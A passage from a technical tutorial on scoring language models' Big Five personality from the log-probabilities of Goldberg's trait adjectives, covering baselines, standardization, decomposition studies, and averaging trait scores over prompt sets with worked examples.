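But "N/A" isn't always free of content. Zhou and colleagues describe a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both are replaced with "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards "yes". Using random words instead didn't solve the problem. In an adjective prompt, "N/A is a very" might resemble a badly completed form, which could make "careless" more likely for reasons unrelated to the template.

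Blank templates can also show whether a correction is needed. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire, not an adjective test, to five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. When the answer options had no letters, four of the models chose "very accurate" for every item, and even when the item was left blank, so their answers did not depend on what the item said. Dividing by the blank-template probabilities removed this bias and made the answers more varied, but it exposed a second bias, as the answers now depended on the order of the options. One model scored 2.23 out of 5 for neuroticism with the options in one order and 2.77 with the order reversed.

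### Subtracting another persona or another model

A researcher can also compare two subjects directly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, did this with trait adjectives, although theirs came from older studies of racial stereotypes and not from the Big Five. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, paired each with a version in standard American English, and put both into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be". The score for an adjective is

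score = average over pairs of [log P(adjective | African American English) − log P(adjective | standard English)]

Hofmann and colleagues prove that a word's commonness cancels because the same word appears in both terms. For GPT-2, the adjectives most strongly linked to African American English were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". *Aligning to What?* (2025) later used the same technique.

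Because these scores are differences, they show that GPT-2 links "rude" more closely to one way of speaking than to the other, but not whether "rude" is a likely description of either speaker. Similarly, if the two subjects were "I" and "my doctor", a positive score for "kind" would mean only that the model is more likely to apply the word to itself than to the doctor.

Researchers can also compare two models on the same prompt. Subtracting a base model's log-probabilities from those of its instruction-tuned version shows what the further training changed. This also removes anything the two models share, so "curious" scores zero if both models assign it the same log-probability. The effect of word frequency cancels only to the extent that both models learned similar frequencies.

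With many models, a researcher can subtract the average of the whole group. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) does this for 1,018 models and 10,000 passages of text, using a method called double centring. For adjectives, it would be

double-centred score = log-probability − the model's average over adjectives − the adjective's average over models + the overall average

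We subtract the model's average because some models give every adjective on the list a low probability, for instance because they are more likely to begin with "As an AI". Subtracting the adjective's average over models corrects for how common the word is. This is centring again, but the average now comes mostly from other models, so the model still has a profile after the subtraction. That profile is relative to the group, so if every model in the group describes itself as extremely kind, none of them will stand out as kind.

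### An example with two words

The following invented numbers are one model's log-probabilities for "kind" and "uncharitable" in a sentence about itself and in two possible baseline sentences.

| | kind | uncharitable | kind minus uncharitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a very" | −4.0 | −13.0 | 9.0 |
| Baseline 1: "She is a very" | −3.0 | −14.5 | 11.5 |
| Corrected with baseline 1 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
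| Baseline 2: "The debt collector is a very" | −6.0 | −12.0 | 6.0 |
| Corrected with baseline 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

Without correction, the model appears very agreeable, since "kind" is about 8,100 times as probable as "uncharitable" when it describes itself. But "kind" is about 99,000 times as probable when it describes an unspecified woman. The corrected difference for its self-description is −2.5 (disagreeable) relative to its description of the woman and 3.0 (agreeable) relative to its description of a debt collector.

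All three results are correct, but the first mostly reflects English vocabulary, and the other two answer different questions. No baseline gives a true zero, so "this model is agreeable" is incomplete until the researcher names the baseline, such as "compared with how it describes people in general". For a single model, a large and varied set of people is the easiest baseline to interpret. Repeating the calculation with a second baseline is worthwhile because it shows which traits change sign.

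### Comparing models with one another

Models also differ in how much probability they put on their most likely words. Suppose a second model computes its probabilities from raw scores that are twice as large as the first model's. This is the same as running the first model at a temperature of 0.5, so the gaps between log-probabilities roughly double in both the main prompt and the baseline. The corrected difference of −2.5 in the example becomes about −5.0, which makes the second model look twice as disagreeable even though it ranks every word in the same order.

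Real models differ in how strongly they respond to a prompt. Oyama and colleagues report how much a prompt raised the log-probability of a whole reply, and on one set of texts the average increase ranged from 68.5 to 112.4 across eight models. Part of that range comes from what the models had been trained on, so sharpness can't explain all of it. Still, when two models differ this much in their response to prompts, a larger trait score for one is weak evidence that its self-description is more extreme.

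The usual remedy is to standardize the scores, separately for each model:

standardized score = (corrected score − mean of the model's corrected scores) / standard deviation of the model's corrected scores

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the 100 adjectives. If the first model's corrected scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the second's have a standard deviation of 4, the differences of −2.5 and −5.0 both become −1.25, so the models correctly get the same score. Subtracting the mean doesn't change a trait score, because a trait score is one pole's average minus the other's, but it matters when comparing single adjectives. Oyama and colleagues warn that this kind of centring can remove meaningful differences between models along with meaningless ones.

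Dividing by the standard deviation carries a similar risk. A model that describes itself in more extreme terms will also have a larger standard deviation, and standardizing will hide this. The researcher can instead divide by how much the model's log-probabilities vary in sentences about other people. If one model's log-probabilities vary twice as much as another's when both describe the same few hundred people, the first is probably sharper in general. Dividing by that variation corrects for general sharpness but keeps any extra extremeness that appears only in sentences about "I". This fails if training has made the model sharper only when it speaks as the assistant.

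A few extremely low log-probabilities can inflate a standard deviation. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* raises the lowest 2% of values to a common floor, and the same step would suit a list that includes rare adjectives such as "unenvious". The paper also compares models with different tokenizers per byte of text, because tokenizers can split the same passage into different numbers of tokens. Researchers don't need this adjustment when they compare the same adjective across models, as long as each score is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the word's tokens.

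## Combining adjectives into five trait scores

After correcting the log-probabilities, a researcher has 100 numbers for each prompt, one for every adjective on Goldberg's list. To turn these into a profile, the researcher combines the twenty adjectives for each trait into a single number:

trait score = mean corrected score of the high-pole adjectives − mean corrected score of the low-pole adjectives

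The following invented example does this for extraversion in one prompt, with three words at each pole instead of ten.

| High pole | Corrected score | Low pole | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| energetic | 1.4 | quiet | −0.3 |
| talkative | 0.8 | reserved | −0.6 |
| bold | 0.2 | shy | −1.5 |
| Mean | 0.8 | Mean | −0.8 |

The trait score is 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6, which corresponds to a fivefold ratio because e to the power of 1.6 is about 5. Compared with the baseline sentence, the prompt multiplies the probabilities of the high-pole words by a geometric mean of 2.2 and those of the low-pole words by 0.45, and 2.2 is about five times 0.45. For the high pole, the probabilities of "energetic", "talkative" and "bold" rise by factors of 4.1, 2.2 and 1.2, which multiply to about 11, and the cube root of 11 is 2.2. On the same scale, a score of 0.7 means a twofold ratio, 2.3 means tenfold, and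 −1.6 means that the low-pole factor is five times the high-pole one.

Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities gives each word equal weight. If a researcher averaged the probabilities first and then took the logarithm, the most likely words would dominate the score. If "kind" has a probability of 0.05 and the other nine words for agreeable people have 0.001 or less, "kind" mostly determines the average. But equal weighting also means that an unreliable result for a rare word counts as much as a reliable one for a common word. If some quirk of the prompt lowers the log-probability of "trustful" by 5, the agreeableness score falls by 0.5. Recomputing the score with each word left out in turn shows whether it depends on a single adjective.

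### Averages instead of sums

Subtracting one pole from the other cancels anything that raises or lowers every adjective by the same amount. Suppose one prompt makes the model more likely to begin with "As an AI", so that every adjective's log-probability drops by 3. Both means drop by 3 and the trait score stays the same:

(high-pole mean − 3) − (low-pole mean − 3) = high-pole mean − low-pole mean

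The change cancels exactly only if it is the same for every adjective. A formal prompt that makes long words more likely raises the log-probabilities more for whichever pole has more of them, and a model with a sharper probability distribution enlarges all the differences between adjectives instead of shifting every log-probability equally.

When a trait has more adjectives at one pole than the other, subtracting the low-pole score from the high-pole score cancels a uniform shift only if both scores are averages. If the researcher added up the scores instead, a drop of 3 in every adjective would lower the total for neuroticism's fourteen high-pole words by 42 and the total for its six low-pole words by 18, so neuroticism would fall by 24. The other four traits would not change, because each has the same number of words at both poles. The model would therefore appear much calmer whenever it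 was likely to mention being an AI.

When the words in each pole are averaged, each of the six words for calm people counts for a sixth of its pole, while each of the fourteen words for anxious people counts for a fourteenth. An error of 3 in "unenvious" moves the neuroticism score by 0.5, but the same error in "fretful" moves it by only about 0.2. If every word had an independent random error of the same size, the neuroticism score would be only about 9% noisier than the others. Shared errors are a greater danger because four of the six words for calm people begin with "un-", and the same feature of a prompt may affect all four.

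The formula also assumes that each adjective belongs to one trait and counts as much as any other word at its pole. Assigning a word to only one trait is sometimes strange. On Goldberg's list, "demanding" marks low agreeableness, but its negation, "undemanding", marks low neuroticism. Goldberg's groups come from people's ratings, and the words might group differently in a language model's probabilities.

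### Recovering the traits from 208 stories

Suh and colleagues ran the main direct test of this. They used stories from PersonaLLM, an existing dataset in which GPT-4 plays characters who are high or low on each of the Big Five. GPT-4 wrote ten personal stories of about 800 words for each of the 32 possible combinations, with instructions not to mention the character's traits explicitly. Removing the stories that used trait words anyway left 208 of the 320.

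Scoring the 100 adjectives after each story gave Suh and colleagues a table with 208 rows and 100 columns. They centred each column and then applied singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a large table into a few simple patterns. It works as follows:

1. Find one number for each adjective (its loading) and one for each story (its position) so that multiplying them together reproduces the table as closely as possible. A story with a high position has raised scores for adjectives with positive loadings and lowered scores for those with negative loadings.
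2. Subtract this pattern, called a component, from the table.
3. Repeat the search on what is left. Each new component is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and accounts for no more of the table than they did.

After five rounds, the approximation is

centred score of an adjective after a story ≈ s₁u₁v₁ + s₂u₂v₂ + … + s₅u₅v₅

where each v is the adjective's loading on a component, each u is the story's position on it, and each s is a singular value, which gives the size of the component. This has the same form as the factor equation for people's ratings, with stories in place of people. A component's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. If the stories differed only in how outgoing their narrators were, and every adjective responded in proportion, one component would reproduce the whole table and the others would have a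 size of zero.

For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the first five components accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and the sixth was markedly smaller than the fifth. It would be unfair to compare this figure with the 22.4% that five factors explain in people's ratings of 435 adjectives. People's ratings contain a lot of individual noise, and Goldberg had picked his 100 adjectives because they marked five factors clearly. Most importantly, GPT-4 had instructions to vary exactly five things, which made five large components likely from the start. The figure is therefore poor evidence that a model would arrive at five dimensions if it described an ordinary variety of people.

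A more informative test is whether the components can predict the traits GPT-4 had been told to portray. Suh and colleagues predicted each trait from whether a story scored positive or negative on the matching component. They also tried lasso regression, which learns from labelled stories how to weight the 100 log-probabilities and sets the weights of the less useful adjectives to zero. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on test stories, where guessing would give about 50%.

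| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 rates the author directly | 59 | 69 | 97 | 69 | 56 | 70 |
| DeBERTa, trained on labelled stories | 88 | 79 | 100 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| Components, Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 73 | 90 | 79 | 77 | 79 |
| Lasso regression on labelled stories, Llama 3.1 70B | 86 | 88 | 96 | 96 | 89 | 91 |

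The components did better than GPT-4's direct ratings on every trait except extraversion, even though GPT-4 had written the stories. Suh and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from an earlier paper. The components did worse on average than DeBERTa, an older and much smaller Microsoft language model that had learned from labelled examples. When the adjective method also used labels, it did better than DeBERTa on average, though not on openness or extraversion. There were only 208 stories in all, so the test sets were small and a gap of four or five points could be due to chance.

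Average accuracy also varied across the nine models tested, from 67% to 79% for the components and from 86% to 91% for the regression. With regression, the base version of each Llama model was more accurate than its instruction-tuned version. The figures for Mixtral 8x22B match those for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to three decimals on every trait with both methods, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

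Suh and colleagues describe the component method as unsupervised, which is true of the decomposition but not of how they matched components to traits. Singular value decomposition doesn't determine which trait each component represents or which end is the high pole. They matched components to traits by reading the words with the most extreme loadings and by checking which trait labels each component predicted on the training stories. Without labelled stories, they could have used only the words. Component 1 clearly matched extraversion, which it predicted with 90% accuracy, compared with 51% to 59% for the other four traits. Component 2 matched openness less clearly, predicting it with 80% accuracy but also predicting extraversion with 66%.

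### Components that mix traits

The adjectives alone would often have been a poor guide to which trait each component matched. This table lists the three most extreme adjectives at each end of each component and the component's accuracy on the training stories for its matched trait.

| Component | Matched trait | Largest positive loadings | Largest negative loadings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
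| 1 | Extraversion | careless, energetic, disorganized | introspective, quiet, reserved | 90% |
| 2 | Openness | anxious, introverted, withdrawn | daring, energetic, creative | 80% |
| 3 | Agreeableness | kind, helpful, generous | rude, distrustful, complex | 82% |
| 4 | Neuroticism | nervous, anxious, high-strung | rude, unsympathetic, undemanding | 73% |
| 5 | Conscientiousness | haphazard, shy, disorganized | assertive, efficient, harsh | 80% |

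The agreeableness component matches its trait fairly well. "Careless" has the largest positive loading on the extraversion component, and four of the ten largest positive loadings belong to words for unconscientious people. None of the ten largest positive loadings on the openness component belongs to an openness word. "Complex", "introspective", "deep" and "intellectual" load on it with the same sign as "unintelligent" and "uncreative", though their loadings are small. The component looks more like a contrast between anxious, withdrawn people and bold, creative ones. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence is imperfect but still conclude that components and traits match one to one. Their labels support this conclusion in terms of which trait each component predicts best, but the loadings do not show that the model's probabilities sort the adjectives into Goldberg's five groups.

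Part of the mixing may come from the analysis rather than the model. Psychologists usually rotate their components, turning the five axes within the space they span until most words load mainly on one of them. Suh and colleagues describe no such step. Even in human ratings of 435 adjectives, which Cutler and Condon reanalysed, only extraversion looked much the same before and after rotation. The other four unrotated components differed from the familiar traits. Without rotation, we would therefore expect mixed loadings even from a model that grouped the words exactly as people do.

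The stories may also have contributed. If GPT-4 tends to write extraverts as people who rush into things, "careless" will rise along with "energetic" because the stories show both traits. Some of the mixing probably also reflects how flattering the words are, since "organized", "steady" and "neat" all load on the same side of the agreeableness component as "kind". *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to analyse three classic sets of trait words and found a single broad factor running from undesirable to desirable traits. This factor correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in the original data.

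A trait score with Goldberg's fixed groups avoids some of these problems. "Careless" counts only towards conscientiousness, however it behaves in the stories. Suh and colleagues also found some support for the groups. Across the stories, adjectives for the same pole of a trait had strong positive correlations, and adjectives for opposite poles had strong negative ones. But some adjectives from different traits were moderately correlated, such as "introverted" and "introspective". If "careless" and "energetic" rise in the same prompts, the extraversion score will go up as the conscientiousness score goes down, although the two scores have no words in common. The five scores in a profile are therefore not independent evidence, and a researcher should report how they correlate.

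### Three traits from the words alone

Suh and colleagues had their model describe people, whereas Cutler and Condon compared the adjectives directly by correlating DeBERTa's internal vectors for the blanks in their sentences. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, which take the place of the 899 sets of ratings in the human data.

The model and human data agreed well on individual pairs of adjectives. Three-quarters of the 94,395 correlations had the same sign in both, and only 4.5% were statistically significant in the human data but had the opposite sign in the model's. The words most similar to "fearful" were "insecure", "cowardly" and "fretful" for the model, and "cowardly", "fretful" and "gullible" for people.

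To compare whole components, Cutler and Condon used Tucker's congruence coefficient, which measures how similar two lists of loadings are:

congruence = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of the same adjective in the two analyses. A value of 1 means the loadings are proportional. By the convention Cutler and Condon follow, values above 0.95 count as the same component and values of 0.85 to 0.94 as fairly similar. After rotation, agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness had congruences of 0.79 to 0.85 with the human versions. Cutler and Condon call them well recovered, though most of this range is below the 0.85 threshold for fair similarity. Neuroticism and openness did not appear as separate components. In the unrotated solution, the model's fourth component mixed the two, with "introspective", "philosophical", "emotional" and "complex" among its strongest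 words, and only seven of the 435 adjectives loaded mainly on the fifth.

Seven of eight wordings of the sentence gave the same first three components. The choice of model mattered more. Small compressed models did badly, and a model trained to detect toxic comments recovered only one dimension. None of the 18 models produced a separate component for neuroticism or openness. Cutler and Condon point out that these two traits were already the weakest of the five in people's ratings. They doubt that both belong among the most basic dimensions, but they don't conclude that the traits are unimportant.

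The difference in design probably explains why one study found five traits and the other three. GPT-4 was instructed to make half of its characters neurotic and half emotionally stable, so the characters differed in a way that the adjectives for neuroticism could reflect. Cutler and Condon's adjectives could group only through their meanings and typical uses. Even so, the two studies have a similar weakness. In the stories, the component for neuroticism gave the least accurate predictions, and "complex" and "creative" had large loadings on it alongside "nervous" and "anxious". The scores for neuroticism and openness are the least secure of the five in an adjective profile.

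### Describing people and describing the model

Both studies concern what a language model has learned about how people use trait words. A generous person is probably also kind, and a model needs to capture this to predict text well. Whether the Big Five are also the dimensions along which language models differ is a separate question. A novelist may know which traits go together in other people without that knowledge revealing anything about the novelist's own character.

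More recent work has strengthened the case that models learn the structure of people's descriptions. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used millions of volunteers' ratings of fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave", and computed how 385 of these scales correlate across characters. They also had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct play characters from opposite ends of each scale, and represented each trait as the difference in the model's internal activity between the two ends. The relations among these representations closely matched those among the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was still 0.71 after they removed pairs of scales that people treat as near-synonyms, so similarities in word meaning, such as between "kind" and "nice", don't fully explain the match.

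But Geng and colleagues found two main dimensions where the adjective studies found three or five. The first, from ignorant and lazy to knowledgeable and diligent, accounted for 37% of the variance, and the second, from cold to warm, accounted for 22%. Both also appear in research on how people form impressions of others. The number of dimensions thus depends on the traits, the measurements and the method of analysis. A model can reproduce human trait relations very well even if the Big Five are not the most prominent pattern in those relations.

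To find out how models differ from one another, a researcher has to collect answers from many models, just as psychologists collect ratings of many people. Contreras (2026) did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using a questionnaire instead of adjective probabilities. Its 300 items covered habits of AI assistants, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested detail. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 items with an agreement scale produced five factors that differ from the Big Five: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. When Contreras split the repeated answers into two halves and analysed each separately, the factors were nearly identical, with congruences of at least 0.957.

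The models also took the 44-item Big Five Inventory. None of the 25 correlations between the new factors and the Big Five was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. This is limited evidence of independence, because with only 25 models a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.6 to be significant, and the largest was 0.53. The analysis can also find only traits that its items cover, so questions about disclaimers and refusals can't produce a factor for artistic imagination. Similarly, Goldberg's adjectives can't produce one for verbosity.

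*Persona Cartography* (2026), which is mainly about training models to have more or less of each Big Five trait, also analyzes how a single model varies between conversations. The researchers generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the assistant. In each conversation, a simulated user played one of 25 character types and followed one of 100 scenarios. At the end, the researchers asked the model 72 questions, each with a forced choice between two answers. They then looked for factors in the answers, using a rotation that allows the factors to correlate.

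Four factors emerged: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to teach or lecture) and epistemic caution (care about what one claims to know). Initiative accounted for the most variance. The factors partly reappeared with other models, and when a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered the questions about the conversations.

The paper reports their reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently the items for a factor rise and fall together. For standardized items it is

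alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. Values above 0.7 are conventionally acceptable, but a long list can reach them with weakly related items. If the 72 questions were divided evenly among the four factors, an alpha of 0.72 would require an average correlation of only 0.13, and 0.87 would require 0.27. The factors are stable enough to measure, but each is a loose collection of tendencies. They also describe how one model's answers change with the user and the situation, which need not be how one model differs from another.

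A third way to create variation is to alter the models. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) analysed 73 to 89 versions of each of three models, made by shifting the model's traits with prompts, examples or further training. The same three behavioural factors appeared in all three models, with congruences of at least 0.92, whereas congruences in random data rarely exceeded 0.58.

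The studies that found five, four and three factors do not contradict each other, because they varied different things and asked about different traits, but none of them found the Big Five. Questionnaires built for the Big Five have had trouble too. Reviewing earlier work in *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that human personality scales do not always reproduce their intended factors when language models answer them.

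None of these studies used the log-probabilities of trait adjectives to compare models, so they don't show what such a comparison would find. A direct test would score Goldberg's adjectives for "I" in many models and apply singular value decomposition to a table with models in place of stories. It would need far more than 25 models, because a centred table can have at most one component fewer than it has rows. Models from the same developer also resemble one another, which reduces the effective number of models. In Contreras's study, dropping OpenAI's four models changed the verbosity factor substantially, lowering its congruence to 0.611.

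Until someone runs that test, researchers should read a trait score as a summary of twenty adjectives. A conscientiousness score of 1.6 means that a model's self-description favours "organized", "thorough" and similar words over "careless", "sloppy" and similar ones, by a typical factor of five relative to the baseline. This holds whether or not conscientiousness is a real dimension along which models differ. The score becomes misleading when adjectives within a pole give conflicting results. If one model gives "organized" a high probability and "careful" a low one, and another does the reverse, both can get the same score. Researchers should then report the adjectives separately.

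## Averaging over a set of prompts, and reading the mean and spread

A trait score describes a model in only one prompt, so describing it across many requires a profile. No published study appears to have computed such a profile from the log-probabilities of adjectives about the model itself. The earlier studies of a model's own personality that Geng and colleagues review use standard questionnaires. Geng and colleagues cite adjective probabilities as a way to recover the Big Five, not to profile a model.

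Two studies come close to the procedure below. Suh and colleagues reported a mean and standard deviation for each of Goldberg's 100 adjectives, but calculated them over stories about other people. *Open Character Training* (2025), a paper on training assistants to have a chosen character, had models choose between random pairs from a list of 144 single-word traits. It repeated the test with three wordings, one of which asked for the trait "you would most like to adopt". This covers a model's own leanings over several prompts, but it produces choices instead of log-probabilities. The procedure below therefore combines the scoring steps already described with standard statistics, and no results have been published for the whole procedure.

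### Building the prompt set

Prompts can differ in at least four ways, including in their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation.

| What varies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Wording | "I am a very", "My character is very", "People find me very" |
| Grammatical subject | "I am very", "The assistant is very" |
| Situation | the user wants help with a tax form, the user has just insulted the assistant |
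| System prompt | none, "Reply in English", a company's customer-service instructions |

An average over prompts makes sense only if all the prompts measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires prompt variants to have the same task, inserted content, answer format and scoring method. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' English, recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. By these standards, prompts are interchangeable only if they differ in wording alone. "The assistant is very" may describe someone other than the model, and adding an insult to a prompt changes the circumstances in which the model responds.

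The researcher should therefore cross the factors, using every wording in every situation, and report each situation's average as well as the overall one. Differences between situations then can't arise just because one situation happened to get the stranger wordings. *Augmenting Dialog with Think-Aloud Utterances for Modeling Individual Personality Traits by LLM* (2025) crossed factors on a small scale with a Big Five questionnaire. It made eight versions of each prompt by varying whether the question or the answer scale came first, whether the options had numbers or letters, and which end of the scale came first.

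Changing the grammatical subject of a prompt can change the result a great deal. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) had three base models judge whether the writer of a message was warm or cold. When the answer began "You are", the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favoured "warm" for 48% of the messages. When it began "The author is", with the question reworded to match, Llama favoured "warm" for only 7%. OLMo 2, another base model, favoured "warm" for over 99% with both wordings. The models were judging a user rather than describing themselves, but these results are still a good reason to report "I" and "the assistant" separately.

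Each prompt's wording should be checked for small problems. After "I am a", the words "anxious", "imaginative" and all those beginning with "un-" are ungrammatical, which is one reason to put "very" before the gap. The prompt also shouldn't contain any of the adjectives. The stock system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" contains "helpful", which marks high agreeableness on Goldberg's list.

Psychology offers some guidance on which situations are likely to matter. *PTCBENCH* (2026), which tests whether context changes models' personality scores, draws on research in which social surroundings briefly shift people's extraversion and career changes gradually shift their conscientiousness. A prompt set without social situations would be a poor test of how stable a model's extraversion is.

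System prompts that assign a character belong in a separate analysis. Serapio-García and colleagues wrote such prompts from 104 trait adjectives, with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" that gave up to nine levels of a trait. These prompts are useful for measuring how far a profile can move, but including them in the main set would make the mean depend mostly on which characters the researcher picked.

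Every prompt also needs its own baseline, which keeps the wording and situation but puts a different person in the sentence. A prompt that describes an argument may make "rude" more likely in a sentence about anyone, and the matching baseline removes that effect. With one baseline for the whole set, the effect would remain, and any error in the baseline would shift every score equally, so the spread would not reveal it.

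Six wordings in each of eight situations make 48 prompts, and scoring 100 adjectives in each prompt gives 4,800 scores. Also scoring the adjectives for 20 other people in each prompt, as a baseline, raises the total to 100,800. Each score is a short calculation on a downloadable model.

### Mean, spread and standard error

With n prompts and a trait score T for each, the three summary figures are

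mean = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) / n

spread = √[Σ(Tᵢ − mean)² / (n − 1)]

standard error = spread / √n

The spread measures how much the trait score varies from prompt to prompt. The standard error measures how uncertain the mean is, given that the researcher tried only some of the possible prompts. Adding prompts of the same sort reduces the standard error but leaves the spread roughly the same.

Here is an invented example with four prompts.

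| Trait | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Spread | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| Extraversion | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

For agreeableness, the differences from the mean are 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and −1.5. Their squares add up to 3.18, a third of that is 1.06, and the square root is 1.03.

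The means for agreeableness and extraversion are equal, and both correspond to a ratio of about five between the poles. That ratio is a fair summary of every prompt for extraversion, but for agreeableness the ratios in the four prompts are about 8, 6, 11 and 1.1. The model clearly favours the agreeable adjectives in three of the prompts, and in the fourth it favours neither pole relative to the baseline. Without the fourth prompt, the mean log-ratio for agreeableness would be 2.1 and the spread 0.3.

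The uncertainty differs just as much. With four prompts, the usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 3.18 standard errors, which gives 1.47 to 1.73 for extraversion and −0.04 to 3.24 for agreeableness. The agreeableness interval includes zero. It also relies on the scores following a bell curve, which seems unlikely when three are similar and the fourth is far lower. With so few prompts, it is better to report every score.

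When two models answer the same prompts, the researcher should compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose a second model scores 1.8, 1.6, 2.1 and −0.1 for agreeableness. The first model scores higher on every prompt, by 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so the mean difference is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.03. This difference is hard to detect from each model's mean and spread alone, because the second model's mean is 1.35 and both spreads are about 1. Much of that spread comes from the fourth prompt, where both models score much lower, and subtraction removes that shared drop.

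### What a large spread can mean

The low agreeableness score in prompt 4 has several possible explanations, and the number itself can't distinguish them.

If prompt 4 is another wording of the same request, such as "People find me very", in an otherwise identical conversation, then the model's self-description is sensitive to phrasing, and the spread is a kind of measurement error. If prompt 4 instead follows an insult from the user, a lower score describes how the model presents itself when insulted, which a researcher may well want to know.

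The prompt may also not suit the method. "Right now I am very" measures a passing mood rather than a trait, and a prompt that is rarely followed by an adjective gives scores for words the model would almost never write. Adding up the probabilities of all the adjectives on the list, as described earlier, detects when adjectives are unlikely but not when the prompt measures mood.

The researcher can find out by writing more prompts like the odd one. If prompt 4 followed an insult, the researcher can keep the insult and reword the sentence five times. Scores such as 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 would point to the situation, while 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 would point to the original wording. The researcher can drop a prompt that doesn't fit, but should set the rule for dropping prompts before looking at any trait scores. Otherwise it is too easy to dismiss an inconvenient result as a bad prompt.

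A small spread also needs caution. The extraversion scores in the example barely vary, but that may be because none of the four prompts contained anything to make an assistant more or less outgoing.

### Separating prompts from adjectives

Agreeableness falls by 2 between prompt 1 and prompt 4. This could happen because all ten high-pole words fell by 1 and all ten low-pole words rose by 1, or because "kind" and "warm" each fell by 10 and the other eighteen words did not change. Statisticians call a shift in the whole list a prompt effect, and a shift in particular words an interaction between prompt and adjective. An interaction suggests that the sentence suits those words poorly.

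To measure the two separately, the researcher can turn each word's corrected score into its own estimate of the trait:

word's estimate = 2 × (corrected score − midpoint), with the sign reversed for low-pole words

The midpoint lies halfway between the high-pole mean and the low-pole mean in that prompt. In the earlier extraversion example, with three words at each pole, the midpoint is 0. "Talkative" scored 0.8 and "shy" scored −1.5, so their estimates are 1.6 and 3.0. The six estimates average 1.6, which is the trait score. Each estimate then splits into four parts:

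word's estimate in one prompt = overall mean + word effect + prompt effect + interaction

If the variances of the last three parts are σ²w, σ²p and σ²wp, then for a trait with W words, half at each pole, and P prompts,

squared standard error = σ²w / W + σ²p / P + σ²wp / (W × P)

This is a shortened version of Messing's formula for evaluations that use language models. The full version also has terms for temperature, the model acting as judge, and random variation between repeated answers. Standard software for mixed models estimates all the variances from the table of scores.

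The prompt term doesn't contain W, so a longer list of adjectives doesn't reduce it. Suppose the three variances are 4, 1 and 2. Twenty words and four prompts give a standard error of 0.69. Doubling the number of words lowers it only to 0.60, while using 40 prompts with the original 20 words lowers it to 0.48. Messing shows that when researchers leave out the prompt and judge terms, their 95% intervals shrink as they add items and contain the true value less and less often.

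The simple formula, spread divided by √n, leaves out the word term and so treats Goldberg's words as fixed rather than as a sample from all the adjectives one might have used. Kishore discusses the same choice for a panel of three models that rate texts. Treating the panel as fixed raises a reliability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the claim then covers only those three models' ratings. With the variances above, treating the words as fixed lowers the standard error for four prompts from 0.69 to 0.52, but the result then applies only to Goldberg's words and not to a newer list of adjectives.

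The size of the prompt term depends on the task. When Messing analysed a safety benchmark in which models judge other models' answers, prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge for 43.8%. Another 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the same change of wording. On a multiple-choice exam, accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% over four wordings. Exam questions have right answers, which limit how far wording can move the result, but self-descriptions don't. A small pilot with a few prompts of each kind is the easiest way to find out where the variation lies.

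### Resampling, and paraphrases that are too similar

Resampling gives an interval for the mean trait score without assuming a bell curve. For the set of 48 prompts, the researcher draws eight situations at random from the original eight, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher resamples the six wordings and the adjectives within each pole in the same way, then recalculates the mean. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To treat Goldberg's list as fixed, the researcher resamples only the prompts.

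Resampling the prompts works badly when the set is very small. Four prompts allow only 35 different resamples, and repeating the process more times gives no information about a fifth prompt.

Resampling whole situations matters because prompts that share a situation tend to give similar scores. A common approximation for the number of independent prompts is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

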